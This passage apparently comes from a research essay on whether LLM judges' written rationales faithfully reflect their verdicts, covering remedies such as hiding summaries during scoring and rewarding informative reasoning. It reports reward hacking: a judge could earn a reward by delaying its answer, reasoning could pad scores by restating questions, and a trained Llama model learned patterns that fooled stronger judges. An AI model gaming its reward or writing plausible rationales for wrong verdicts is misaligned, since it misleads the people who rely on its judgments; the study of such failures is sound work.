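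The protocol requires several calls in sequence and produces many ties. Without labels, the judges called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs a tie, but almost never did so with the ordinary prompt. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but a judge that returns one most of the time also has fewer preferences for a label to reverse. Most preference data record a winner, so calling ties this often could lower accuracy on those data.

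Fixed notes can still be biased, because the judge may already favour one summary while writing them. The published prompt also includes the summaries, so the judge could ignore its notes when scoring. A stricter design would hide the summaries during scoring, which makes the verdict probability p(y|z) instead of p(y|x,z). A judge that ignores its notes could then only guess. However, a judge could still write its decision into the notes, and the verdict could not draw on any detail the notes left out.

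A third remedy scores a rationale by whether another model can reach the verdict from it. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning, then have GPT-4o-mini use what remains to answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match. Adding this score to the reward for a correct answer made the reasoning more informative and raised CIR, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gains remained under a stricter test that also removed restatements of the question, since a model could otherwise raise its score by repeating the question in its reasoning. The method requires two extra model calls per rationale.

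This reward would be weaker for judges because, with two possible verdicts, random answers match half the time. Deleting the letter of the verdict may still leave a sentence that says the second response is stronger. The readers in *PRIMEAPE* could recover most wrong verdicts from the rationales, so persuasive mistakes would score well. Yu and colleagues also add the two rewards with equal weight, so a wrong answer with clear reasoning earns as much as a right answer with unclear reasoning. Multiplying the rewards, as in the combined reward for human reasons, would avoid that.

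They also tried adding CIR itself to the reward. This preserved accuracy too, but it requires forcing an answer at about ten points in every chain of thought, and a judge could earn the reward by committing to its answer later. Fine-tuning on a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning was simpler. On eight tasks where the reasoning had almost no effect, 64 solutions from o3-mini raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4. Training a judge this way would again require supplied rationales, which may have been written to justify the label if their author knew it.

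### When only the preference probability matters

A developer might reply that a judge used only for its preference probability does not need a faithful rationale, because the rationale is just working space. On this view, the weighing, indifferent and declaring judges are interchangeable on the ocean example, and rewarding better explanations would use annotation and compute to improve text that nobody reads.

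This reply holds if nobody acts on the rationale and someone has measured the judge's accuracy on the kind of comparisons it is used for, such as ranking answers from a familiar source. The developer should then also test whether the judge needs a rationale, since a judge that is just as accurate without one could answer immediately and save several hundred tokens.

The reply fails when a person reads the rationale to decide whether to trust the verdict, because a coherent rationale offers little reassurance if the judge writes equally coherent rationales for its wrong verdicts.

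Judges that supply rewards are a harder case, because reinforcement learning searches for responses the judge rates highly, and these may soon look unlike anything in the test set. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reasoning judges produced better models than non-reasoning judges, according to a stronger reference judge. But with enough training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

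Wang, Liu and colleagues used their two 30-billion-parameter judges to train a language model. The model scored 69.1% on creative writing with the judge trained on the combined reward, and 62.0% with the other. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

These results suggest that once another model trains against a judge, it matters what the judge's verdicts depend on. They do not show that the rationale has to be faithful. A judge could ignore its own rationale and still be a good source of rewards if its verdicts depended on the right features of the responses. A faithful rationale would not make a judge that prefers emoji a good source of rewards, but it would let a developer notice the preference and correct it before another model learns to exploit it.
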